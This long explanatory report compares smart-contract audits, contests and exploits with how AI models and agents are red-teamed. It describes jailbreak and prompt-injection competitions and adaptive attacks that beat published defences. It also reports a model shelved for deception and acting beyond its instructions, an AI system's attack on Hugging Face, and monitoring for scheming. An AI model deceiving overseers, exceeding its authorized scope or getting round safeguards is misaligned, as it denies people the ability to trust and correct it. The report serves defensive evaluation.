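Smart-contract developers have less chance than MCP's maintainers of patching a flaw before anyone exploits it, so many use private audits or audit contests before launch. After launch, they can offer bug bounties.

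### Private audits

In a private audit, a project hires a security firm and agrees on a scope, which lists the contracts to examine and specifies the exact version of the code. For example, OpenZeppelin first audited Balancer from 8 February to 15 March 2021. It examined one version of the code for two kinds of trading pool, for the central contract that held the money, and for everything these depended on. Auditors read the code, usually run automated tests, and write a report that grades each flaw by severity. The developers then fix the flaws, the auditors may check the fixes, and the contract goes live.

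These reviews are fairly small. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts*, a 2019 analysis of 23 audits by the firm Trail of Bits, gives a median of ten findings and four person-weeks per audit, much less time than the TLS researchers spent on one draft. Most findings are also minor. Beyer (2026) collected 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 firms for *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, and the firms had rated only 17.2% of them critical or high.

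### Audit contests

An audit contest is closer to a public attack phase, because it has a fixed start and end and is open to many people. The platform Code4rena calls the reviewers "wardens" and the project the "sponsor". A contest there runs as follows:

1. The sponsor publishes its code and puts up a prize pool.
2. Wardens look for flaws and submit their reports before the deadline.
3. The sponsor comments on how severe each flaw is, and a judge makes the final decision on severity and validity.
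4. The judge can group reports that describe the same flaw, in which case the wardens who submitted them share the award, according to Code4rena's *Judging criteria*.
5. The wardens and the sponsor have 48 hours to check the judge's decisions. Under Code4rena's *Awarding process*, the platform then calculates the payments.

Cantina, another platform, gives 10 points for a high-severity flaw and 3 for a medium one, and lowers the score when several people report the same flaw.

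Judges have no measure like NIST's gate counts for deciding whether a flaw is serious. A third platform, Sherlock, reduces the problem by having sponsors state rules that their contracts must always obey. Under Sherlock's *Criteria for Issue Validity*, a report that shows how to break one of these rules can earn medium severity even if the damage is small or unknown. For example, if the sponsor states that an administrator can call a certain function only once but the code allows a second call, that is a valid medium-severity finding. The judge can still reject reports that conflict with common sense, such as one in which a user breaks a rule about the contract's balance by donating money to it and harms nobody.

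These rules serve much the same purpose as the security claims in a cipher competition. They are less precise, but attackers can refute them by demonstration, and the maintainers of an agent protocol could write similar ones. For example, A2A's maintainers could have stated that no client can access another client's conversation without permission.

Contests are much shorter than cryptographic evaluations such as the first AES round, which lasted about a year. Code4rena contests last 3 to 7 days, according to *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025), which drew on 352 of them. Runtime Verification, an audit firm, describes contests of a few weeks.

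Even a short contest can attract many reviewers. In one that ended in November 2026, 896 people submitted reports for a share of $50,000, and the organizers confirmed 72 distinct flaws of high or medium severity. *Shuttle* (2026) reports these figures and describes an AI workflow that finished third in the contest. The workflow found 34 of the 72 flaws, the second most of any entrant. Even this strong entrant missed over half the confirmed flaws, so the organizers evidently gained a lot from having many reviewers.

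Audit contests may not last in their present form. Sherlock now labels its contest instructions as deprecated and replaced by an "audit engine".

Ethereum, a blockchain that hosts many smart contracts, offers the nearest precedent for a protocol like MCP. Before an upgrade named Fusaka, the Ethereum Foundation held a contest to find flaws in the code of the blockchain itself. Gnosis and Lido, two organizations that depend on Ethereum, together contributed $125,000. *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition* (Ethereum Foundation, 2025) tied the prize pool to the worst flaw found. The pool was $50,000 if that flaw was low-severity and could reach $2 million for more serious ones. The foundation promised to publish an official report of the findings afterwards.

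Some contests cover code that is already in use, so wardens may find a flaw that a thief could exploit immediately. Code4rena has a special procedure for these "live criticals" to encourage prompt reporting. If several people find the same flaw, only those who followed the procedure can be paid from the prize pool.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty starts once the contract is live and may have no end date. The project publishes what the bounty covers and how much it will pay for each level of severity. A researcher reports a flaw privately, ideally with a demonstration on a copy of the contract, and the project confirms the flaw, repairs it and pays. If the code cannot change, the project may have to move users' money to a new contract.

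A bounty works only if the finder prefers the reward to the money in the contract. In September 2026, hackers withdrew $320 million from the Liquid Network, a bitcoin trading platform, and told its operator to fix a bug before they would return it. They sent back $266.5 million and kept about $47 million as their "reward", according to Greig (2026) in *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft*. The alleged bug was in the platform's software, not a smart contract, but a smart-contract developer could face the same kind of negotiation.

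### Balancer, November 2025

Balancer lost its money through a flaw that one of its auditors had reported four years earlier. Its contracts manage pools of tokens in which users swap one token for another at a price that depends on the pool's balances. The attacked pools held tokens of similar value. To compare them, the code multiplied each amount by an exchange rate and always rounded down. When a trader asked for a fixed amount from the pool, the code rounded that amount down, so the trader paid too little.

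For ordinary trades the error was negligible. But Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenZeppelin, show what happened when the attacker swapped just 17 of a token's smallest units at a rate of about 1.058. The true result was 17.99, and the code recorded 17, an error of about 5.5%. The attack had two stages:

1. The attacker traded away nearly all the tokens in a pool, so that such tiny amounts mattered. This needed little money up front, because Balancer let users make a batch of swaps and settle only at the end.
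2. The attacker repeated a sequence of three swaps that exploited the rounding error, until most of the pool's value had become the attacker's.

Estimates of the loss differ partly because other projects had copied Balancer's code. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the loss at over $125 million, of which victims reportedly recovered about $45 million.

Four firms had reviewed parts of Balancer. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) and Brener and colleagues give the history of two of them.

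| Date | What happened | State of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin audited the original pools | Rounding function present but harmless, because these pools did not use exchange rates |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits carried out its first audit | Absent, though the firm found similar rounding errors |
| July–September 2021 | Developers added pools that used exchange rates | Introduced |
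| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin audited changes to an original pool | New pools outside the scope |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits audited one kind of new pool | Reported, with "undetermined severity" |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits audited the kind of pool that attackers later drained | Present, but the mathematics library was outside the scope |

The original developers knew about the danger. They wrote in a comment beside the rounding function that there was no error unless someone overrode the function that supplied the multiplier. The developers of the new pools overrode that function, and a later version of the comment omitted the warning. The whole pool's safety depended on this assumption, so a code comment was a poor place to record it.

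More time alone would not necessarily have helped. Trail of Bits noticed the rounding problem within about three months of its introduction, but could not determine whether anyone could exploit it and recommended further automated testing. Nobody is known to have stolen funds through it for four years, although a successful attacker stood to gain millions. A public contest might have brought in someone willing to pursue the problem. If Balancer had promised that rounding would never favour the trader, a reviewer could also have earned a reward under a rule like Sherlock's for showing that it did. Such a finding would have given the developers a reason to fix the problem before anyone knew how serious it was.

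### Cetus, May 2025

Cetus is an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Users can deposit tokens for others to trade against, and the contract calculates how many tokens each deposit requires. One step multiplies a number by 2^64. The result has to fit in 256 bits, so the original number has to be below 2^192.

Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) explains that Cetus's code was supposed to reject numbers too large to multiply safely, but its limit was far too high. On 22 May 2025 an attacker requested a position so large that it produced a number just above 2^192. Multiplying that number cut off its leading digits and left almost nothing, so the contract accepted a single unit of a token as full payment. The attacker then cashed in the position for other people's tokens. The loss was $223 million, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. The operators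 of the Sui network voted to freeze the attacker's wallets, which kept about $162 million from leaving the network, according to crypto.news.

The audit firm OtterSec had found a very similar flaw in early 2023, in a version Cetus had written for another blockchain. The developers fixed it by adding a check, but they made a mistake in that check when they moved the code to Sui a couple of months later. OtterSec and MoveBit audited the Sui version without finding the mistake. A third firm, Zellic, reported only informational findings in April 2025, a month before the attack.

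It is unclear how much of this was the auditors' fault. Cetus attributed the flaw to an open-source library, which Dedaub thinks may have been outside the audits' scope. If the auditors were meant to check the library, as many as three firms simply overlooked the flaw. If not, Cetus had paid for several reviews of a contract whose safety depended on a function that nobody had agreed to check. Agent developers could easily leave the same gap by commissioning a review that covers a tool server but not the SDK it is built on.

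### Code that changed after the review

A smart contract's code is fixed, but developers can still change how the contract behaves. Users send requests to a permanent contract, which passes them to a second contract that developers can later replace. Beyer found that setup and upgrade problems rose from about 4% of audit findings to about 11% after 2022, and attributed the rise to this design.

Nomad, a bridge for moving tokens between blockchains, lost $190 million in August 2022 through a flaw that appeared after an upgrade. Fortune (2022) reported that hundreds of people took part in the attack, whereas a single group usually carries out such attacks. The firm Quantstamp had audited Nomad, but Luna Tong, writing for Zellic, uses the case to show how tracking unaudited code can reveal serious bugs.

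The exchange GMX lost about $42 million in July 2025 because a patch for an earlier flaw had introduced a new one, according to Halborn. Any attack phase in which designers repair flaws as attackers report them carries the same risk, because the final version then contains code that nobody has had time to attack.

### KelpDAO and the systems around a contract

An attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO on 18 April 2026 without exploiting a flaw in any contract. OpenZeppelin described the theft as the largest DeFi exploit of the year up to then. KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH and ran a bridge for it. Before the bridge released tokens on one blockchain, a service called a verifier had to read another blockchain and confirm that someone had locked the same number there.

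The attacker worked on the verifier's sources of information:

1. The attacker broke into two of the computers from which the verifier read the other blockchain, and installed software that could send it false answers.
2. The attacker flooded the remaining computers with traffic, so that the verifier had to rely on those two.
3. The attacker sent the bridge a message about 116,500 rsETH that nobody had locked. The verifier confirmed the message, and the bridge released the tokens.

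KelpDAO had configured the bridge to require only one verifier. LayerZero, whose technology the bridge used, recommended using several, but single-verifier setups were common and appeared in its own reference materials. After the attack, LayerZero stopped confirming messages for applications that relied on a single verifier. MCP has a similar weakness. Padilla found that its standard setup tool creates remote servers without authentication. Reviewers who examine only the code, or only the written protocol, will miss defaults like these.

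The damage then spread to Aave, a separate service that lends money against deposited tokens. The attacker deposited most of the stolen rsETH there and borrowed $190 million against it. Aave's contracts also worked as designed, but they accepted a token that had lost its backing. This was a composition failure, like the theft of a private file through two MCP servers.

OpenZeppelin argues that no ordinary audit would have caught the problem, because auditors do not usually examine how a project configures other companies' systems or what happens when those systems fail. That is probably right about the agreed scope of such an audit, though an auditor could still have asked how many verifiers the bridge used. OpenZeppelin sells the broader, continuous reviews it recommends.

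Many of the largest thefts have even less to do with code. Beyer attributes about 44% of losses from early 2022 to March 2026 to stolen keys, phishing and social engineering. In April 2026 attackers took about $280 million from Drift, a DeFi project, by gaining control of its administrative powers. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that observers suspected the attackers had tricked someone into granting access. DefiLlama recorded $8.84 billion in losses for 2026 up to 28 November, of which $6.36 billion came from one theft at the exchange Binance.

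### Economic attacks

In an economic attack, someone uses a contract's normal functions in a combination that its designers did not expect to be profitable. Beanstalk issued a currency meant to hold a stable value and let its token holders vote on proposals. In April 2022 an attacker took out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, and used it to pass a proposal that transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. The loss was $181 million. Omniscia, which had audited the project, said the attack was outside the scope of its audit.

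More often, the attacker manipulates a price. A lending contract might look up a token's price on a small exchange, where an attacker can drive it up with a few large trades and then borrow against the inflated value. Beyer counted 43 cases of price manipulation, with losses of $666 million. Price manipulation accounted for 8.6% of all losses and 4.3% of audit findings.

Auditors who compare code with its specification can miss these attacks, because the code does what the specification requires. Reviewers of agent protocols face the same problem with prompt injection. In both cases, reviewers need to start from what an attacker wants and look for any way the attacker could get it.

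### Whether audited projects lose less

*SoK* estimated that an audit can cut the average probability of an exploit by a factor of four. It started from 1,080 projects listed on DefiLlama and combined two databases of audits as they stood in June 2022. This is a better comparison than a list of hacked projects that had audits, which can't show how often audits fail because it leaves out all the audited projects that weren't hacked.

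The true effect could be smaller, since teams that pay for an audit probably also have more experience and test their code more carefully. It could also be larger, since audited projects may hold more money and attract better attackers. The estimate is encouraging, but separating the effect of audits from these differences would require something like assigning audits at random. The estimate is also from 2022, and both attackers and auditors now have much better tools.

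In Beyer's data, 105 of the 218 thefts and exploits between January 2022 and late March 2026 hit projects with at least one public audit. These accounted for about $4.3 billion of the $7.76 billion lost. We can't calculate a failure rate for audited projects from these figures without knowing how many audited projects stayed safe.

Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, also compares what auditors find with how attackers steal. Logic errors, poor code quality and weak input checks made up 37.6% of findings but only 3.8% of losses. This could mean that auditors spend time on flaws that rarely matter, or equally that they catch these flaws before anyone can exploit them. Beyer warns that the findings and the thefts come from different populations, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

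In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) examined 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and found a public audit history for 68. In 46 of these, the attack exploited something outside the scope of every audit they found. In 20, it exploited something that at least one audit had covered. There was not enough public evidence to classify the other two.

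Incidents outside the scope of the audits accounted for 94.4% of the money lost in the 68 cases. Two very large incidents dominated that figure, but without them it was still 72.1%. This suggests that a project with a limited budget might gain more from widening the scope than from paying for another review of the same contracts. The study counted only projects that suffered an incident, so it does not show that auditors did well on the code they examined. The security company ack3, where two of the three researchers work, published the dataset.

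### Contests compared with private audits

There are few good comparisons of contests with private audits, and most people who discuss the question sell one or the other. Consensys Diligence, which sells private audits, nevertheless called contests "tremendously successful in various ways" in *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024).

Raw counts of findings are a poor guide. Zellic, which sells audits and owns Code4rena, criticizes a sales presentation that advertised 248 high-severity findings from a contest with a $60,000 prize pool. A pool that size usually covers about 3,000 lines of code, so the claim implied about one high-severity flaw every 12 lines. Zellic suspects the seller counted the same flaws many times.

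Even accurate totals are hard to compare. The November 2026 contest found 72 serious flaws, while a typical Trail of Bits audit from before 2020 had ten findings, but the amount and quality of the code may have been completely different. The order of the reviews also matters, because contestants who examine code after a private audit have fewer easy flaws left to find. A fair test would give both groups the same unreviewed code and the same budget, then count how many of the known serious flaws each group found.

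### The auditors' defence and the audit badge

After the Balancer attack, some commentators questioned whether audits were worthwhile. Brener and colleagues replied that OpenZeppelin had found more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws before they reached users, and that prevented thefts get no headlines. This is a fair point, but attackers would probably have missed or ignored some of those flaws. Beyer cites work by Perez and Livshits, who found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable, though an auditor's critical finding is more credible than a tool's warning.

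Trail of Bits said more about what it had changed. The firm explained that few people in 2021 considered rounding errors a serious danger. It had rated the arithmetic in Balancer's new pools "Moderate", but would now rate as "Weak" code that lacks a thorough approach to rounding.

Others in the industry see progress. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* quotes Mitchell Amador, head of the bounty platform Immunefi, as saying in 2026 that "protocol security has improved dramatically". The two largest thefts in April 2026, from Drift and KelpDAO, did not exploit flaws in smart contracts. This is consistent with Amador's view, but users lose their money whether or not a contract flaw is to blame.

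Brener and colleagues blame the gaps at Balancer on separate audits with different scopes, and recommend a long-term relationship with at least one firm that follows every change. OpenZeppelin would profit from that arrangement, but Balancer's history supports the recommendation. Several good firms reviewed the project, and none was assigned to check whether the parts were still safe together after each change.

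Users rarely know any of this when they see that a project has been audited. OpenZeppelin acknowledges that the industry has often treated "audited" as meaning "secure", and Gattermayer and colleagues found that people take the label as assurance about a whole project. An agent registry could create the same false confidence by marking a tool server as having survived a public attack phase. To be useful, the label would have to name the version and settings that attackers tested, and the registry would have to remove it when either changed.

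## How AI models and agents are red-teamed

AI companies attack their own models before release and invite some outsiders to do the same. The company usually decides which outsiders take part, what they examine and what they may publish, so this resembles a private smart-contract audit more than a cipher competition. But some exercises have been open to anyone, and one that Anthropic ran in February 2025 came close to a public attack phase.

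Most of this work tests models and agents rather than the text of protocols such as MCP. It still matters for agent infrastructure because nobody can tell from a specification how often a model will follow an instruction hidden in a web page.

### Company staff and invited testers

AI companies employ most of the people who can red-team models expertly and at scale, as Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) note in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. These staff can test a model throughout its training, while outsiders have usually started later. OpenAI gave outside testers some early checkpoints (snapshots from partway through development) of its o3 model, as well as the versions it was considering for launch. The testers included the US and UK government institutes and three independent labs, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses*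 (2025).

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with external testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI must approve anything they publish, which it says protects confidential information and catches factual errors. Until a model is public, its outputs and any work the tester produced with it are confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, and never makes the payment depend on the results, which removes one reason to go easy on the model. But OpenAI could refuse permission to publish a serious finding, and a tester who hopes to be invited again has a reason to soften criticism.

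Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it tried to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. Repeating that work would have taken more computing infrastructure than most outside labs have, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The maintainers of an agent protocol could easily record their responses to reviewers in the same way.

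In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models. This included access to the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against the companies' wishes.

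### Government testing and the 30-day framework

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the NIST centre behind the AI Agent Standards Initiative, also test models by agreement with developers. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

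The government has pressed developers harder than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

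This gives the government more power over a release than any other outsider has, but the public does not know what kind of finding would lead it to use that power. In November 2026, The Information reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In its cipher competitions, by contrast, NIST published the minimum strength it required and a report after each round.

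### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside an AI company, with access to some of its staff, records and unreleased models. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), argues for embedded assessors in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, the version outsiders usually tested, so even excellent testing of that version would have come too late. Apollo was trying to become an embedded assessor itself, but its point about timing is sound.

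Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The assessors would see the unpublished evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

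The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though METR has none of a regulator's legal powers.

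On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The assessment describes a broader right to redact than the October announcement did, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

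*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier and much lighter METR review, gave the public a more complete account. It was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Deeper access can therefore leave readers with less of the evidence behind a conclusion, because assessors see more that the company wants to keep secret.

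OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it names in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
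- Transluce has six weeks from early December to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire is examining the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These arrangements are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It will study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. A complete version of its report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is taking no payment and will disclose which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

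Apollo Research may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the company's right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

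Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that assessors would get "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the programme breaks that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

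For MCP and A2A, most of what embedded assessors negotiate for is already public, since anyone can read the specifications and SDKs. But many of the applications that run agents are proprietary, and the application controls whether text from a web page can lead to an outgoing email. An attack phase might therefore combine open attacks on the protocol with embedded assessors at the companies that make the most popular clients.

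### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own closed tests. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorized scope and one about reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

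This is good evidence that a closed review can stop a release even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, for a model it had already described as state of the art. An open contest might not have exposed this problem, because the model misbehaved during ordinary tasks without an attacker provoking it. A company can measure that kind of failure by running the model on thousands of tasks and reading the records.

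But the case is hard to learn from. Outsiders do not know what score the model needed, how far it fell short or whether earlier models had narrowly passed. They learned of the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. A different company could have had the same results and released the model.

### Open competitions against agents

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 AI agents for a share of $171,800. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each giving an agent a job, some tools and rules to follow. Contestants scored by getting the agent to break a rule, for example by revealing private data or making a prohibited payment. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

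The red-teamers made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, a success rate of about 3.3%. When the researchers reused the strongest attacks to test 19 models, nearly all of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each unselected attack had an independent 3.3% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.967^100, or about 97%. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures.

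The researchers found little connection between an agent's resistance to attacks and its size or general ability. They turned the best attacks into a benchmark for testing later models. No developer is known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of the results.

Gray Swan hosted a later competition on prompt injection through material an agent reads, such as emails, websites and code. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The targets included agents that write code and agents that operate a computer. Contestants found at least one successful attack on every model.

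*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026), the paper on the competition, reports attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is out of date, but the seventeen-fold difference suggests that the choice of model can greatly affect the security of an otherwise identical agent.

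CAISI and its partners then tried the successful attacks on other models and in other scenarios. Some families of attack worked on many models and in many scenarios. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An organizer with limited money could therefore have attackers target the most resistant model available, then try the successful attacks on others. Publishing attacks also requires care, because an attack that works on one company's agent may endanger the users of several others. CAISI receives the competition data, including contestants' strategies, and plans to use it to improve its own security tests.

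OpenAI held an open contest in August 2025 for its two gpt-oss models, with a $500,000 prize pool. Participants had to find new kinds of vulnerability, including deception, improper use of tools and theft of data. But OpenAI had already released the models under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that OpenAI could therefore no longer revoke access if someone found a serious harm. The findings came too late to affect the release, but they could improve later models and help people build defences.

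### Anthropic's public test of February 2025

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. To stop jailbreaks, Anthropic built constitutional classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. It based their training on a written list of permitted and prohibited content, called the "constitution".

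*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round of attacks. Anthropic invited experienced red-teamers to attack a prototype over about two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

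Anthropic then built a more practical version. It cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but needed 23.7% more computing power.

Anthropic opened this version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. By its count, 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 chat messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

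The week had most parts of a public attack phase. Anthropic fixed the dates and the target, defined success in advance, let anyone enter, paid winners and published the outcome, all before it used the classifiers to protect a major release. Attackers could read a paper about the method but could not inspect the classifiers themselves. The week mainly lacked a rule for what would happen if someone won. Anthropic had never claimed that the classifiers would stop every universal jailbreak, so the winning entry did not refute a precise claim. Three months later, the company deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4.

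The public found a universal jailbreak in a week, while the invited experts found none in two months. But the experts attacked a prototype that was stricter than the version the public attacked, so these results don't show that the open test worked better. The open test does show that a version which had done well on 10,000 automatic attacks still had a weakness that people could find in a few days.

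*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version of Anthropic's design, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic made this change after further red-teaming exposed weaknesses in the earlier design, so the week of public attacks was at most one of several causes.

### What adaptive attackers do to published scores

Developers often publish a low attack success rate for a defence after testing it against a fixed set of known attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, watches how it responds and revises the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.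 The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

A contest for human attackers offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants. They got past every defence in the contest.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies here too, since a defence that works only against attackers who don't adapt to it depends on their ignorance. The researchers had more time and attempts than many real attackers would get. A criminal who sends one malicious email to an agent may never learn why it failed. But criminals can practise privately on a copy of a popular agent, so a developer should not rely on attackers having few attempts. In an attack phase on agent infrastructure, a benchmark of old prompt injections would be a poor substitute for people who are free to invent new ones.

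### Comparison with cryptographic competitions

| Practice | Public design | Stated claim | Open entry | Published attacks | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST cipher competition | Full specification and code | Numerical minimum | Yes | Yes | NIST can reject a candidate |
| OpenAI's invited testers (2025) | No | Varies by test | No | With OpenAI's approval | Company |
| METR at Anthropic (2026) | Only assessors see internal details | Varies by assessment | No | Findings, with redactions | Company |
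| Apollo Research at OpenAI (2026) | Only assessors see internal details | Four written claims | No | Findings, with redactions | Company |
| Gray Swan competitions | No, attackers can only use the agents | List of forbidden actions | Yes | Results, but few of the attacks | None for the organizers |
| Anthropic's public test (2025) | Method only | Eight questions to protect | Yes | Summary of results | Company |

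Hiding a model's design hinders attackers less than hiding a cipher's does. Contestants in these competitions have beaten every agent without seeing how the models work inside, whereas nobody can break a cipher just by entering text into it. But, as with a cipher, a hidden design makes it hard to tell whether an agent that survives is robust.

Stated safety claims are becoming more common. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and Apollo's OpenAI pilot has four such claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single counterexample would refute. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. This claim is vaguer because it doesn't specify how reliable detection must be. For example, a monitor might detect such reasoning nine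 times in ten, and someone would have to decide whether that is enough.

The greatest difference is that AI developers judge their own products, as the MCP maintainers do, whereas NIST does not own the candidates in its competitions and loses nothing when it rejects one. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can rule against its own product, but outsiders cannot tell how often that happens because they do not see the cases in which a company had similar results and went ahead.

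### The case for closed testing

Some attacks would produce dangerous knowledge if they succeeded. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, experts may need a version without safeguards, and they have to judge whether its answers are correct. OpenAI has given such versions to selected testers under strict security. Opening this testing to everyone would be reckless, and publishing successful attacks with the model's answers would be worse.

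Anthropic's test of its classifiers suggests a partial reply. The company invited anyone to attack the safeguards and published how many people succeeded, but not the answers they got. The problem is smaller for agent infrastructure, because organizers can fill a test mailbox with invented invoices that reveal nothing dangerous if attackers extract them. The method of attack may still work on real agents, so organizers would need to give developers time before publishing it. OpenAI asks for a similar delay in the principles for assessors that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

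Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep unreleased models private. Training details could help competitors, and a model with weak safeguards could do harm if it got out during testing. Neither reason applies to the text of an open protocol such as MCP, whose maintainers already publish the text before release.

A more serious objection is that AI companies release models far more often than NIST chooses ciphers, so a year-long test could end after the model had become obsolete. But Anthropic's public test lasted eight days and Gray Swan's first competition lasted a month. MCP's new release calendar has room for a test of similar length. A month of attacks will miss flaws that take years to find, as those in Rainbow and SIKE did, but it would still be worthwhile if the alternative is no organized attack.

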